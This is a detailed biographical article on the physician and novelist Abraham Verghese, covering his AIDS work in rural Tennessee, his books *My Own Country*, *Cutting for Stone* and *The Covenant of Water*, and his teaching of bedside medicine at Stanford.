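# Abraham Verghese: physician, novelist and Stanford professor of medicine

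## Medical training and AIDS care in rural Tennessee

Abraham Verghese, born in Addis Ababa in 1955, is an American writer and infectious disease physician who teaches medicine at Stanford University. He has published two memoirs and two bestselling novels, and he campaigns for the physical examination, in which a doctor looks, touches, taps and listens for signs of disease. His first book, *My Own Country* (1994), is a memoir about treating people with AIDS from 1985 to 1989 in Johnson City, a town of about 50,000 in the hills of east Tennessee.

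### Medical school and residency

Verghese's parents came from Kerala, in southern India. In a passage of *My Own Country* reprinted by Litro Magazine, Verghese writes that they were among some four hundred Indian teachers whom Emperor Haile Selassie hired for Ethiopia's new high schools. Verghese entered medical school in Ethiopia, but in 1974 a Marxist military government overthrew the emperor. He later told the interviewer Jyotsna Sreenivasan that the new rulers closed the university and wanted the expatriates to leave. He joined his parents, who had already moved to New Jersey. According to the profile *Abraham Verghese* in Humanities (2016), he could not enter an American medical school without first earning a bachelor's degree, so he worked as a hospital orderly.

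Verghese finished his studies at Madras Medical College in India. Stanford University dates the degree to 1980 and the encyclopedia entry *Abraham Verghese* dates it to 1979, possibly because only one of them counts the internship at the end. His favourite professor there taught him to percuss a patient's chest before sending the patient for an X-ray. The doctor lays one finger on the chest and taps it with another. Lung full of air sounds hollow, while fluid or solid tissue sounds dull. The student decides what he has heard, then checks his answer against the X-ray. The same professor taught his students to notice the odours of particular illnesses.

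To practise a specialty in the United States, Verghese then needed a residency, the years of supervised hospital work that follow medical school. He was now a foreign medical graduate, a doctor working in the United States with a degree from abroad, and his choice of hospital was narrower, partly because graduates of American schools had first pick of the posts. American hospitals had more residency posts than American schools had graduates. The federal government subsidised hospitals for their residents but gave medical schools nothing comparable for adding students. In a later CBS television report, summarised in California Healthline's *Foreign Physicians*, one speaker explained that hospitals already hiring every American graduate could find more residents only abroad. The posts American graduates left were mostly in city and county hospitals, where the remaining patients were poor and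 uninsured because the insured middle class had left for the suburbs.

Verghese describes the work at those hospitals as gruelling. Residents drew blood, started drips and wheeled patients to X-ray, often on call every other night, with little teaching. Some hospitals ran what doctors called "pyramid" residencies, taking foreign graduates for a first year of chores and never promoting them to the second. Older graduates of his Madras school told him by telephone which places to avoid, and he slept on their couches as he crossed the country by Greyhound bus looking for a post. Indian students still found this worthwhile, and Verghese told PBS for its report *Going Home* that reaching America was "an almost mythical quest". The United States also depended on foreign doctors, and still does. Nearly one in four of its physicians trained abroad, according to *How immigrant doctors fill critical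 gap in U.S. healthcare system* in the Harvard Gazette (2025).

Verghese found something better than a county hospital in Johnson City, where East Tennessee State University had a new medical school and had just started a residency in internal medicine. In a passage quoted in a Synapsis essay (2025), he recalls that the mountains seemed a beautiful place to bring his bride. He trained there until 1983, at the veterans' hospital and the community hospital next door, which local people called the Miracle Center. Foreign doctors had come there before him. One night he tried to phone a cardiologist named Patel but reached the house of "Urology Patel", who sent him on to that of "Gastroenterology Patel", whose teenage daughter answered in a perfect Appalachian accent.

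From 1983 to 1985, Verghese trained in infectious diseases at Boston City Hospital. Success in academic medicine there depended on laboratory research, which he found slow. When a post opened in Tennessee, he took it and returned in October 1985.

### AIDS in Johnson City

HIV is a virus that destroys the immune system over years. AIDS is the late stage of the infection, when microbes that a healthy body holds in check cause severe disease. By October 1985 doctors could diagnose HIV with a blood test that had come into use that spring. They could treat many of the secondary infections, including pneumocystis pneumonia and the thick growths of Candida, a yeast, that made swallowing painful. They could also relieve pain and explain to families that touching the patient was safe. But they had no treatment for HIV itself. The first drug, AZT, arrived in 1987 and had disappointing results. Nearly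 every patient who reached the late stage died until combinations of drugs that suppressed the virus came into use in the mid-1990s.

Verghese later told the magazine Territory that in those days "we didn't know causes, we didn't know how it spread". That describes 1982 better than 1985, when researchers had already identified the virus. He is more persuasive on what the disease did to his specialty. He and his contemporaries had gone into infectious diseases because a clever diagnosis and the right antibiotic could raise a dying patient "like Lazarus", and now they had patients whom no diagnosis could save. He recalls asking Della, his physician's assistant, what they were going to do for a man hours from death, and she answered, "We are going to be with him."

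The first person with AIDS to reach the Johnson City hospital came into the emergency room on 11 August 1985, two months before Verghese arrived. In the opening pages of his memoir, *My Own Country* (1994), excerpted by Barnes & Noble, Verghese imagines the man driving home down Interstate 81, too ill to go on and afraid to stop. The hospital staff thought the case was a freak event. By 1989 Verghese was caring for 81 people with HIV, 68 of whom were gay men, injecting drug users or both, according to a 1995 review of the memoir in the London Review of Books by Richard Horton, who became editor of *The Lancet* that year. Verghese told Sreenivasan that he had been following 100 AIDS patients alone. That figure looks approximate, since the Kirkus review of the memoir also put the total at a little over 80.

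The other 13 would include these people in the book: a man infected by a blood transfusion during heart surgery; his wife, who caught the virus from him; a haemophiliac infected by a clotting product; and two sisters infected by the husband of one of them.

Tennessee still treated homosexuality as a felony, Horton notes, and some of Verghese's colleagues were openly hostile. When he took an X-ray to a radiologist, the radiologist asked why he bothered with gay men and said they deserved to die. A pharmacist disclosed a patient's diagnosis to a dentist without asking the patient or Verghese. Families often behaved better than he had feared. "Family trumped prejudice," he told Territory, explaining that people tended to set aside their beliefs about homosexuality or AIDS when the sick man was their own son or brother.

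Verghese thought his foreignness helped explain why so many people confided in him. In *One Story in the South Asian American Diaspora*, the literary scholar Hiroko Arima points to a passage where he supposes that a patient could more easily tell sexual secrets to an Indian doctor than to a white man who might have been the local judge or preacher. If he was right, the trait that had sent foreign graduates to unwanted hospitals also brought him patients whom a native doctor might never have seen.

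### The map and "Urbs in Rure"

Eighty-one HIV patients was surprisingly many for a country practice. To find out where the infections had come from, Verghese marked the cities his patients had come from on a map of the United States. The marks clustered on the coasts, in New York, Miami, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Yet many of these patients had grown up around Johnson City. They had left as young men, usually for places where they could live openly as gay men, and had come back when they fell ill.

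Inferring from the map where patients were infected depends on how long HIV takes to cause AIDS, commonly eight to ten years in an untreated adult. A man who became ill in Tennessee in 1987 had therefore probably caught the virus around 1980, when he was living in Manhattan or San Francisco and HIV was far more common there than in the Appalachians. Verghese called this pattern of men coming home years after they had left the "return of the native".

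However, the marks recorded where people had lived, and the place of infection had to be inferred from that. The inference is strong for someone who spent the whole period in San Francisco, but weaker for a man who visited a city occasionally or frequented the interstate truck stop where, as Kirkus Reviews mentions, local men met for anonymous sex.

Verghese described the pattern with two colleagues, Berk and Sarubbi, in *Urbs in Rure* (Latin for "the city in the country"), published in the December 1989 issue of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. The paper was part of a series of commentaries on AIDS. In an introductory note, the series editor, Merle Sande, admitted that for 18 months the series had drawn its clinical information from the large centres of the epidemic. Sande added that fighting stigma where AIDS was rare might matter as much as treating pneumocystis pneumonia. Verghese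 and his co-authors described their experience in Johnson City and advised rural doctors and health officers on how to prepare for the spread of AIDS, which they considered inevitable.

A series of patients from one practice can show that something happens, but it is a poor guide to how often. After 1989 nobody could reasonably claim that AIDS would stay in the big cities, and health officers had a mechanism to look for. Dividing the 81 patients by Johnson City's population would not give a meaningful rate, however, because Verghese's reputation drew patients from neighbouring states. Others were not counted because they left the area for treatment. *HIV/AIDS in Rural America* (1997), a National Rural Health Association review, describes research in which rural patients drove two hours or more for treatment because they feared gossip or could not find a local doctor willing to treat them.

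A survey in neighboring North Carolina gave a better measure of how many people with HIV had returned to their home state. For *The Geography of AIDS* (1994), Cohn, Klein and colleagues sought to survey 390 consecutive adults with HIV at one teaching hospital in the summer of 1990, and 325 completed the form. Of these, 37% thought they had caught the virus while living outside the state, and 20% had been diagnosed elsewhere. Sixty percent had moved to North Carolina since 1980, and 61% of them were natives of the state, so returning natives made up a little over a third of respondents. Among those who moved, 88% gave social support as a reason and 54% gave their health.

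The homecoming Verghese had described was therefore real and common, but it did not account for most infections in North Carolina. The comparison is inexact because the survey recorded states while Verghese had marked cities, so a man infected in Charlotte would count as a local case in the survey but an urban one on Verghese's map. Among the rural patients alone, 52% thought they had acquired HIV in a metropolitan area, according to the National Rural Health Association's review. The North Carolina figures also rely on patients' beliefs about where they were infected, whereas Verghese inferred the place from the cities where his patients had lived.

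In *Urbs in rure redux*, Roberts, Collmer and colleagues (1997) examined the records of adults treated for HIV at a Virginia university hospital between 1982 and 1993. Minorities and women infected by men made up a growing share of the patients. In the last three years of the study, there were almost as many Black women as Black men. Patients who believed they had caught the virus in Virginia were more likely than others to name a rural place and to report several heterosexual partners, and less likely to report sex between men. Later writers describe a first wave of people who brought HIV home from the cities and a second wave of people who caught it from one another in rural areas.

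Johnson City fits that account only in part. In *A Profile of Rural Southern Appalachian HIV Patients*, a thesis at East Tennessee State University, Brooks (2010) examined the records of 100 patients from the town's community HIV clinic between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 88 were white and 70 were men who had sex with men, so the clinic's patients were still much like Verghese's. It is unclear whether those men had caught the virus in distant cities, because Brooks collected data on migration but did not have time to analyse them.

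Between 1999 and 2023, the death rate from HIV fell by about 6.5% a year in metropolitan areas but by only 3.9% a year in rural areas, where it remained lower throughout, according to *Trends in HIV-related mortality by sex, race, age, and region*.

### *My Own Country*

The memoir appeared in May 1994, after Verghese had left Tennessee to study at the Iowa Writers' Workshop. Most of its chapters follow particular patients. Will Johnson, a businessman and devout Christian, was infected during heart surgery. He believes the virus comes from the devil and keeps his illness secret. Vickie McCray nurses her husband, who infected her, as he develops dementia. Luther Hines is skeletal, covered in sores and furious with everyone. Verghese describes their bodies in clinical detail and also records their jokes and family quarrels.

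Verghese also tells his own story. He grew up an expatriate in Ethiopia and felt a stranger in India, and he wants to belong in Tennessee. He is proud when a friend who runs a service station calls him a "good ole boy". He is also hard on himself. He is terrified of being seen when he enters the town's gay bar to give a talk on AIDS prevention. He is late for family occasions and often goes back to the hospital after putting his son to bed. When he pricks himself with a needle from work, he leaves his wife "to face her fear in silence" until tests show that he is not infected. Near the end, a hospital administrator tells him that AIDS patients, some of them drawn from other states by his reputation, are costing too much, and he decides to leave.

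Reviewers mostly admired the book. Perri Klass, in a *New York Times Book Review* notice excerpted by LitLovers, thought its greatest strength was the way it wove together AIDS, the South, immigration and the medical profession. Michael Dorris, however, found Verghese oddly detached and the book less gripping than it should have been in his Los Angeles Times review, *A Country Doctor Faces the Era of AIDS* (1994). He closed with admiration for the doctor's work "but also with a regret" that Verghese had not faced the hard questions he put to himself. Grove Atlantic's page for *My Own Country* (2025), a new paperback edition, quotes that sentence but leaves out the regret.

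The memoir was a finalist for the National Book Critics Circle Award, and *Time* named it one of the best books of the year. Mira Nair directed a film version for the cable channel Showtime in 1998, with Naveen Andrews as Verghese. Verghese told Sreenivasan that some Indian families in Johnson City grumbled because he had described their parties and the van that brought their spices.

The literary critic Rajini Srikanth, whose essays Arima discusses, objected that Black patients are missing from the book and thought its portrait of a Pakistani doctor prejudiced. The doctor is apparently Aziz, a conceited resident whose manners, Verghese writes, made local people think worse of all foreigners. Verghese admits he may have overachieved to make up for him. Arima adds that a junior doctor at Duke Hospital, who appears in the book only as "a black intern", was the one person who warned the Johnsons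 to mention the transfusion if Will's health ever changed strangely.

Horton, who had read the book under its British title, *Soundings*, praised the portraits but criticized Verghese at greater length. He complained first that Verghese had thought too little about what a good death is. In the book, a man named Ed is dying, and his partner Bobby knows that he wants no heroic treatment. Ed's relatives insist on it and prevail, and he dies badly. Horton accused Verghese of not taking a side and suggested that voluntary euthanasia was the logical extension of comfort care. But Ed had asked doctors to leave off treatment, not to end his life, and the problem was who had the authority to speak for him. Elsewhere in the book, Verghese vows to use morphine more effectively after learning that efforts to prolong life had made one patient's last hours worse. That resolution is sound, but Horton has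 a point that Verghese leaves open what to do when a partner and a family disagree.

Horton's second charge was vanity. He wrote that Verghese disapproves of medicine's high-technology heroes and then makes himself into another hero. Some of the book supports this. At an Indian party, Verghese tells a group of teenagers about his dangerous work and enjoys their admiration. Srikanth reads the scene as a triumph, while Arima sees it as closer to self-mockery. Verghese himself asks in the book whether his compassion for gay men and for the underdog was "merely a posture", so it is hard to accuse him of hiding the problem. But confession can also flatter the person confessing, and he moves on without an answer, much as Dorris had complained. In passing, Horton lists "the useless rituals of physical examination" among the routines that had begun to bore Verghese, an odd phrase given that Verghese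 later built a teaching career on defending them.

Horton's last criticism concerned an April 1993 article in which Verghese called for a new medical specialty, "Aidsology". Horton thought this betrayed the spirit of the memoir. Only 30% of American physicians worked in primary care, compared with 70% in Britain, and he thought another specialty was the last thing the country needed. Verghese's years in Tennessee offer some support for Horton's view, since a doctor who treats every case in a region wears out, and colleagues who would rather not treat AIDS patients can send them to that doctor. They also offer some support for Verghese's, because rural patients suffered from a lack of expertise. Brooks cites evidence that they were less likely than others to receive combination therapy or the drugs that prevent pneumocystis pneumonia. No separate specialty took hold in Johnson City. Its community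 clinic became a state-supported HIV centre in 1999, run by infectious-disease physicians.

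## The Iowa Writers' Workshop and the later books

By 1990 Verghese had spent almost five years treating AIDS patients in Johnson City with little help, and he was burning out. In an interview on Penguin Random House's *Cutting for Stone* page, he says he wanted to keep treating AIDS but needed a break first. He had been writing stories and essays to stay sane, and he told Sreenivasan that he had taken a short summer course at the University of Iowa "on a lark". He then sent two stories to the university's Iowa Writers' Workshop, a graduate programme for novelists and poets. If it rejected him, he planned to take a break anyway and support his family by working in emergency rooms.

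After the workshop accepted him, Verghese gave up his tenured post, cashed in his retirement savings and drove to Iowa with his wife and two young children. He now thinks it was "a very selfish thing to put my family through", though he also calls it self-preservation. Boyle (2023) reports in *A dying patient inspired this doctor to follow his dream* that a patient named Frank had helped him decide. Frank knew that AIDS would soon kill him, and he told Verghese he felt sorry for people who died without having followed their dreams.

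Verghese has given slightly different accounts of what he went to Iowa to write. Soon after *My Own Country* appeared, he told Sreenivasan that he had wanted to describe the human side of the AIDS crisis. Fifteen years later, in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Pen and stethoscope*, the plan was an "epic medical novel". He may well have wanted both, but the earlier account fits better with what he wrote first.

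Verghese carried a briefcase to his first class, where the other students wore jeans and work boots and discussed writers he had never read. He borrowed armfuls of books from the library to catch up. His own writing was crude, he says, but it had strong material. His classmate Tom Grimes recalled that many of the other students' stories were about dating. Verghese worked one day a week in the university's HIV clinic and spent the rest of his time reading and writing, while the bills piled up.

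Verghese finished his Master of Fine Arts degree in 1991. That October *The New Yorker* published "Lilacs", his story about a man with AIDS who kills himself. The literary agent Mary Evans had sold the story to the magazine, and it helped him get a contract for *My Own Country*. He then took a hospital job in El Paso, Texas, partly because it would leave his nights and weekends free. He wrote his first two books there.

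### Detail in medicine and fiction

Verghese likes to quote a saying he heard both in medical school and at Iowa, "God is in the details", and he told Humanities that it holds for both medicine and writing. One of his favourite medical aphorisms, "beware of the woman with the glass eye and the big liver", shows what he means. A surgeon may have removed the woman's eye because of a melanoma, a cancer that can reappear in the liver many years later. The two details seem unrelated until the doctor works out the story that connects them. A novelist does the reverse, starting with the story and choosing details that let a reader infer it.

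Verghese says that when other doctors ask him about a puzzling patient, he can often help because the patient's story resembles one he already knows. He also admires the old comparisons doctors used to remember signs of disease, such as the "strawberry tongue" of scarlet fever. He complains that doctors have coined nothing as colourful in fifty years, despite the new diseases.

However, he is wary of the label "doctor-writer" and has put "MD" after his name on only one book, a textbook on infections in nursing homes. He considers himself a physician first. He told Outlook India that if he stopped practising he would no longer be "a reliable observer", and he told Patel (2023), in *The Great Lie That Tells the Truth*, that he might then have nothing left to say. Cooperman (2025) reports in *What Makes Abraham Verghese Such a Great Storyteller?* that Verghese suspects his books come partly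 from the frustration of keeping patients' stories in, since a doctor can describe a patient's troubles only in abstract terms, even to a spouse.

Medicine has clearly influenced Verghese's fiction. Writing may also have made him a better doctor, but the evidence is mostly his own impression that it makes him ask patients more questions.

### *The Tennis Partner*

*The Tennis Partner* (1998) is a memoir of Verghese's friendship in El Paso with David Smith, a resident at his hospital. Smith had been a professional tennis player and was recovering from drug addiction. Smith, whom Verghese taught on the wards, coached him in tennis. Verghese's marriage was breaking up at the time, and both men came to depend on the games. Smith relapsed and died, despite Verghese's attempts to help.

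Verghese treats drug use as a hazard of the profession. Doctors can get drugs easily, and they learn to hide their distress from one another. He also discussed overwork in Chapter 16's *Ties That Bind*, recalling that the "best" intern in his day was the one who never seemed to go home, and that nobody worried much about what this did to the intern's life. Smith's medical knowledge plainly did not protect him from addiction, though one friendship cannot show how common addiction is among doctors. In 2019 *Slate* ranked the memoir among the 50 best nonfiction books of the previous 25 years.

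### *Cutting for Stone*

After *The Tennis Partner*, Verghese turned down an offer for a third nonfiction book because he wanted to return to fiction. He had told Sreenivasan in the 1990s that he was writing a novel called *The Beautiful Indifference*, which never appeared under that title. His first published novel was *Cutting for Stone* (2009).

*Cutting for Stone* begins in 1954 at a mission hospital in Addis Ababa. Local people pronounce "Mission" as "Missing", and a clerk has typed the hospital's licence that way. Sister Mary Joseph Praise, an Indian nun and nurse, goes into labour, though nobody knew she was pregnant. She dies giving birth to twin boys joined at the head. Thomas Stone, the British surgeon she assisted for seven years, is evidently their father, but he refuses to look at them and disappears. Two Indian doctors at the hospital, Hema and Ghosh, separate the twins, bring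 them up and eventually marry.

Marion, the twin who narrates the book, becomes a surgeon. His brother Shiva never goes to medical school but learns from Hema to repair fistulas, the holes that a long obstructed labour can leave between the vagina and the bladder or bowel. The brothers fall out when Shiva sleeps with Genet, the girl Marion loves.

The title comes from the Hippocratic oath, in which doctors promised not to "cut for stone". Bladder stones used to be common and agonising, and travelling stone cutters removed them with dirty knives. Verghese explains that the oath banned the operation because patients usually died of infection. However, the oath goes on to leave the operation to "specialists in this art", so it can also be read as a promise to stay within one's competence. That reading suits the novel, in which Ghosh has to become a surgeon when Stone leaves, and Shiva is a superb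 surgeon with no degree. The title is also a pun on the family name, Stone. Some reviewers were unpersuaded, and Erica Wagner, writing in the New York Times, thought the title was meant to do too many things at once.

#### Surgery and the plot

Verghese wanted the novel to be "of medicine", as Zola's novels are of Paris. He chose a poor mission hospital because no paperwork, machines or specialists would stand between doctor and patient there. Most of the plot's turning points are medical emergencies. The twins' birth brings Hema and Ghosh together. Years later, while Marion is assisting at an operation on an injured patient in New York, Thomas Stone, whom he does not recognise, looks over his shoulder. When hepatitis destroys Marion's liver, Shiva, who was surgically separated from him at birth, gives him part of his own and dies soon afterwards.

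In one of the best scenes, Ghosh operates on an army officer named Mebratu for a volvulus, a loop of bowel that has twisted on itself. Gas cannot escape, so the bowel swells, and the twist can cut off its blood supply. If Ghosh's knife slips, faeces will spill into the abdomen. He cuts a little at a time, "like a sapper defusing a bomb", and begins to panic when he seems to be getting nowhere. Then he opens the membrane around the bowel, and straw-coloured fluid runs out. A medical reader will be relieved, since bloody or foul fluid would suggest that the bowel had died or burst. Ghosh puts a finger into the hole as a backstop and cuts along it.

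These observations show, without comment from the narrator, that Ghosh is frightened and careful. The operation also makes him Mebratu's friend, and Ghosh goes to prison because of that friendship when Mebratu later leads a failed coup.

Poornima Apte quoted the same passage as an example of prose that reads like an anatomy textbook. The criticism seems unfair, because each detail affects what Ghosh does next. Wagner gave a better example, in which Hema's thoughts run through the folds, muscles and cells of the scrotum, though nothing in the story depends on these details. Wagner said the reader's mind "goes into a stall".

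#### Ethiopian history

Verghese told Chapter 16 that "the geography and the politics are real; all the rest is made up," though Wagner notes that he altered the chronology slightly. Verghese modelled Mebratu's revolt on the attempt by Haile Selassie's bodyguard to overthrow the emperor in 1960. The story then runs through the emperor's fall, the dictatorship of Mengistu Haile Mariam and the war for Eritrean independence. Genet joins the Eritrean rebels, and in 1979 her comrades hijack an airliner. The police find Marion's name among her contacts, and he flees the country overnight.

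Verghese's own departure from Ethiopia had been less dangerous. He says he wanted to convey what people lost when the old order fell. Some of his classmates became guerrillas and died fighting Mengistu. Meles Zenawi, who later became prime minister, was a year behind him in medical school.

The Ethiopian reviewer Bequele, in *Of Tizita, Saints and Sinners*, recognised much in the book, particularly a scene in which Ghosh's family goes to the prison to look for him. The sentry will not say who is inside but tells them they may leave food, which will go to someone else if Ghosh is not there. Bequele also remembered Keralan teachers who, like Verghese's parents, worked in Ethiopian schools. He doubted that any other foreign novelist had written about the country with as much love.

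Kirkus Reviews, by contrast, complained that the twins' Ethiopian identity "goes unexplored". That criticism is hard to accept in Marion's case, since he insists on pronouncing the country's name as a native does and says the mountains need him to look at them. It is fairer in the case of Shiva, whom Kirkus called an enigma.

Marion gives up a career in America to work at Missing, a homecoming that Verghese did not choose for himself. Bequele asked Verghese, who is a professor at Stanford, "And what in the world are you doing there?" A novelist has no duty, however, to live like his narrator.

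#### Reception

*Cutting for Stone* spent more than 100 weeks on the New York Times bestseller list, according to Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, and Patel puts its American sales at 1.5 million copies. President Obama took it on his summer holiday in 2011. It was a finalist for the PEN/Hemingway award for first books of fiction. The novelist John Irving said he had never read a novel in which medicine was so essential to the storytelling.

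Many critics enjoyed the book but found it overstuffed. Wagner called it "capacious, not to say baggy", and objected that Verghese explains Thomas Stone's past too late for it to matter. Apte noted that the birth takes nearly 150 pages and found many scenes melodramatic. The A.V. Club thought Verghese could not stop himself "from piling on" but was too absorbed to mind much. The Barnes & Noble Review thought he was not fully in control of the novel as a form but found the book's lack of irony refreshing. In the Guardian, Aida Edemariam detected "a certain brutality" in the book's gender politics and noted that real life does not work out so neatly.

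The most serious complaint is that the plot is too neat. A surgeon meets his lost father during an operation, and this is one of several large coincidences the reader has to accept. Readers who like Dickens or Irving probably won't object.

### *The Covenant of Water*

Verghese's second novel took another fourteen years. The University of Iowa (2016) gave its working title as *The Maramon Convention*, after an annual Christian gathering in Kerala. His family belongs to Kerala's Saint Thomas Christians, who trace their church to the apostle's arrival in India in AD 52.

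The idea for the novel came from his mother, Mariamma. When a niece of Verghese's asked her what life had been like when she was five, she filled a series of notebooks with stories in reply. Cooperman reports that she later helped him with research, at about ninety. The novel's opening, in which a twelve-year-old girl marries a widower of forty, also came from his family. His great-grandmother had married a widower at about the same age, and he says the marriage turned out happily. He knew that opening a novel for Western readers with a child bride was risky, but he wanted to upset their expectations. He also wanted to honour his grandmothers, who had both lost children.

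The girl, also called Mariamma, grows up to be Big Ammachi ("big mother"), who runs the 500-acre estate of Parambil. Her husband will not travel by boat, because in every generation of his family somebody drowns, sometimes in very shallow water. The family calls this "the Condition". Her stepson JoJo drowns in a ditch. Her son Philipose, who is partly deaf, becomes a writer and marries an artist named Elsie. Elsie has a daughter, another Mariamma, and then vanishes, apparently drowned.

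A second plot follows Digby Kilgour, a Catholic surgeon who cannot get ahead in sectarian Glasgow and joins the Indian Medical Service. He burns his hands trying to save his lover from a fire and ends up at a leprosy hospital. The two plots meet there when thirteen-year-old Philipose arrives with a choking boy. Digby gives instructions while Philipose cuts open the boy's windpipe to let him breathe, according to the Torogi Chronicles' *A Long-Awaited Comeback* (2024).

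#### How medicine explains the Condition

The younger Mariamma becomes a doctor and solves the mystery after Philipose drowns, by persuading one of her teachers to perform an autopsy. The autopsy points to neurofibromatosis type 2, an inherited disease in which benign tumours grow on nerves, typically those that carry signals for hearing and balance from the inner ear to the brain.

This explains the drownings. People keep their balance by combining signals from the inner ear with what they see and what they feel through their feet and joints. On dry land, someone with a damaged balance nerve can manage fairly well with eyes and feet. Under murky water both are nearly useless, and the person may not know which way is up. The same tumours explain Philipose's deafness. Verghese shows that deafness early and at length, most painfully when it forces Philipose to leave college in Madras, so the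 reader sees an important symptom for hundreds of pages before the autopsy reveals that it was one.

On average, a parent with the disease passes it to half of his or her children, so it can appear in every generation while sparing many relatives. Sundaram (2024) notes in *The Physician's Pledge to Storytelling* that Mariamma also uses her father's journals and the careful family histories kept by the local matchmaker. These histories, kept for arranging marriages, were close to a geneticist's pedigree chart.

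The journals also reveal that Philipose was not her biological father, and that he knew it. Her father is Digby, so she cannot have inherited the Condition. Elsie is alive at the leprosy hospital, blind from the disease. She faked her death to spare her daughter infection and disgrace.

Verghese told his audience in St. Louis that he wanted the novel to span three generations because he had seen medicine progress from naming diseases to understanding and then treating them. The novel ends partway through that process, in 1977, and researchers did not find the gene for neurofibromatosis type 2 until 1993. Mariamma can explain the deaths and train to operate on the tumours the disease causes, but she cannot test a child for it.

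Verghese also describes landscape in clinical terms. Goring, in the Literary Review, quotes a sentence about digging in Kerala, where "rust-tinged water wells up like blood under a scalpel". In a review published by the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh (RCPE), Gavin Francis, a general practitioner, says he tried to list the novel's diseases and procedures but gave up. He especially liked a humbler passage in which Mariamma learns from student nurses how to wash a bedridden patient and change the sheets.

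#### Reception

The book entered the New York Times bestseller list at number 4 in May 2023 and stayed on it for 37 weeks. It was also among the books that American library users borrowed most in 2023 and 2024. Oprah Winfrey chose it for her book club and recorded a six-part podcast with Verghese. He told OPB that he had once lit candles hoping she would pick *Cutting for Stone*.

The length of *The Covenant of Water*, more than 700 pages, divided reviewers less than one might expect. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *'The Covenant of Water,' by Abraham Verghese* (2023) joked, largely as praise, that readers would feel they had lived among the characters for almost a century. The Indian magazine Open compared the book to "a tropical Gone with the Wind". Cooperman liked it but preferred *Cutting for Stone*, because Verghese had grown up in Ethiopia and only spent summers in Kerala.

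Verghese's way of writing may account for some of the novel's sprawl. John Irving, who knows the last line of a novel before he starts, told him that a writer who does not know the whole story is "just an ordinary liar". Verghese tried planning this novel on a whiteboard, but found that his characters would not follow the plan.

The book's sentimentality drew harsher criticism. Andrew Solomon, in the New York Times, thought it had too many good people and compared its India to a curry "substantially softened for the locals" in an American farm town. But he admitted that Verghese's love for his characters had moved him.

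The novel's treatment of caste is the best test of Solomon's complaint. Philipose's childhood friend Joppan belongs to the Pulayar, the landless labourers who work the estate. A schoolmaster treats the two boys as unequal, but Big Ammachi helps Joppan stay in school, and he later becomes indispensable to Mariamma's medical work. Sundaram defends the novel by arguing that Verghese is interested in care that crosses social divisions. She cites Mariamma's care for Lenin, a Maoist rebel. Mariamma treats him in secret, then takes him to a hospital, where his arrest will be public and the police are less likely to kill him.

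That is a good answer for Lenin, since the state in his story is brutal and medicine can protect him from only part of it. It works less well for Joppan. Sundaram concedes that his life may not be typical and that a kind landlord could not guarantee a labourer's education. Verghese shows the injustice of caste clearly, but he tends to let decent individuals repair it.

### Film rights and "Abscond"

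No film of either novel has been released. In 2012 the Danish director Susanne Bier signed on to direct *Cutting for Stone*, with a script by Scott Teems, but no film followed. ComingSoon reported in January 2024 that Winfrey had bought the rights to *The Covenant of Water*. She predicted "a hell of a time" getting it made because it is a story about people of colour. An undated biography from the Sun Valley Writers' Conference lists the film as in production with Netflix, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public confirmation of that, and no announced cast or release date.

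Verghese published a short story, "Abscond", in 2025 and does not seem to have announced another book since. In the Penguin Random House interview, he mentioned a collection of short stories, most of which had already appeared in magazines, but he has apparently not published it.

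## Professorships in Texas and at Stanford, and the teaching of bedside medicine

### El Paso and San Antonio

Verghese became a professor and chief of infectious diseases at Texas Tech's medical school in El Paso, a job that left his nights free for writing. He had turned down several more conventional posts because they would have required him to seek grants and publish research, according to Stanford Magazine's *The Human Whisperer* (2009). Although he was called chief, he was the county hospital's only infectious disease physician. He stayed for eleven years.

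He also trained residents there. In the year of the CBS report on foreign doctors, none of his 24 residents had gone to medical school in America, according to California Healthline. Verghese, who had once crossed the country by bus looking for a residency, was now offering them to others. He put a small advertisement in an Indian newspaper, got about 400 replies and spent days choosing five candidates. Many foreign residents came on a visa that lasted only as long as their training. He explained that most stayed afterward through an exemption for doctors willing to work where nobody else would.

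Critics of this system said it drained poor countries of doctors. Verghese doubted that sending the doctors home would do much for the poor. He told de Sam Lazaro, who reported *Going Home* for PBS, that a doctor who returned to India would either have to treat the rich in private practice or need a missionary zeal that "99 percent of us don't quite possess". He was more impressed by emigrants who set up something lasting in a village or a slum than by those who flew in, operated and left.

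Around 2002 Verghese moved to the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio, where he founded the Center for Medical Humanities and Ethics. He built both subjects into all four years of the medical course and took students with him on bedside rounds. He told Stanford Magazine that medical training "takes lovely people" and makes them somewhat cynical. Students learn to turn a sick person's story into medical language, which they need for diagnosis, and soon they talk about "the diabetic in bed three". He thought that reading fiction, which is full of suffering, could revive some of their lost empathy, and he encouraged students and doctors to write about their feelings for patients. After five years, though, he had found that he preferred seeing patients to running a centre, Spector reported in *Physician returns to the art of healing in medicine* (2008).

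### The move to Stanford

Ralph Horwitz, who became Stanford's chair of medicine, had wanted to hire Verghese since hearing him read from *My Own Country* at Yale in 2001. Verghese arrived in December 2007. Stanford gave him tenure based on his books and essays rather than the research grants it would normally have looked for, and put him in charge of students' training in internal medicine. It also gave him two days a week to write and a second office with someone else's name on the door.

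A year later Horwitz told Stanford Magazine that 21 of the 90 graduating students had chosen internal medicine, compared with the usual eight or nine. This is a single year's figure, though, and Verghese had been teaching there for only about a year.

Verghese holds a provostial professorship in medicine named for Linda R. Meier and Joan F. Lane, and since 2017 he has directed Presence, a Stanford centre that studies human connection in medicine. Stanford's pages differ on whether he is also a vice chair. Stanford Medicine's short biography lists him as vice chair for the theory and practice of medicine, while Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences lists him as vice chair for humanism. His Stanford University profile gives 2023 as the end of the theory-and-practice post and omits the humanism post, so the professorship and the Presence directorship are the safest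 titles to use.

### The iPatient

*Culture shock* (2008), Verghese's essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, opens on his first day in charge of a ward team at Stanford. He found the residents and students in a room full of glowing monitors and suggested that they go and see the patients. He wrote that the team probably felt the scans and laboratory results were all he needed, but "from my perspective, the most crucial element wasn't" there.

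The essay introduced his word "iPatient", meaning the patient as represented in the computer record. A team can read the results and discuss the iPatient at length before anyone has looked at the person. Verghese complained that the person in the bed had become an icon standing for the record. He wrote that the iPatient's blood counts are "tracked and trended like a Dow Jones Index", while the real patients "keep the beds warm".

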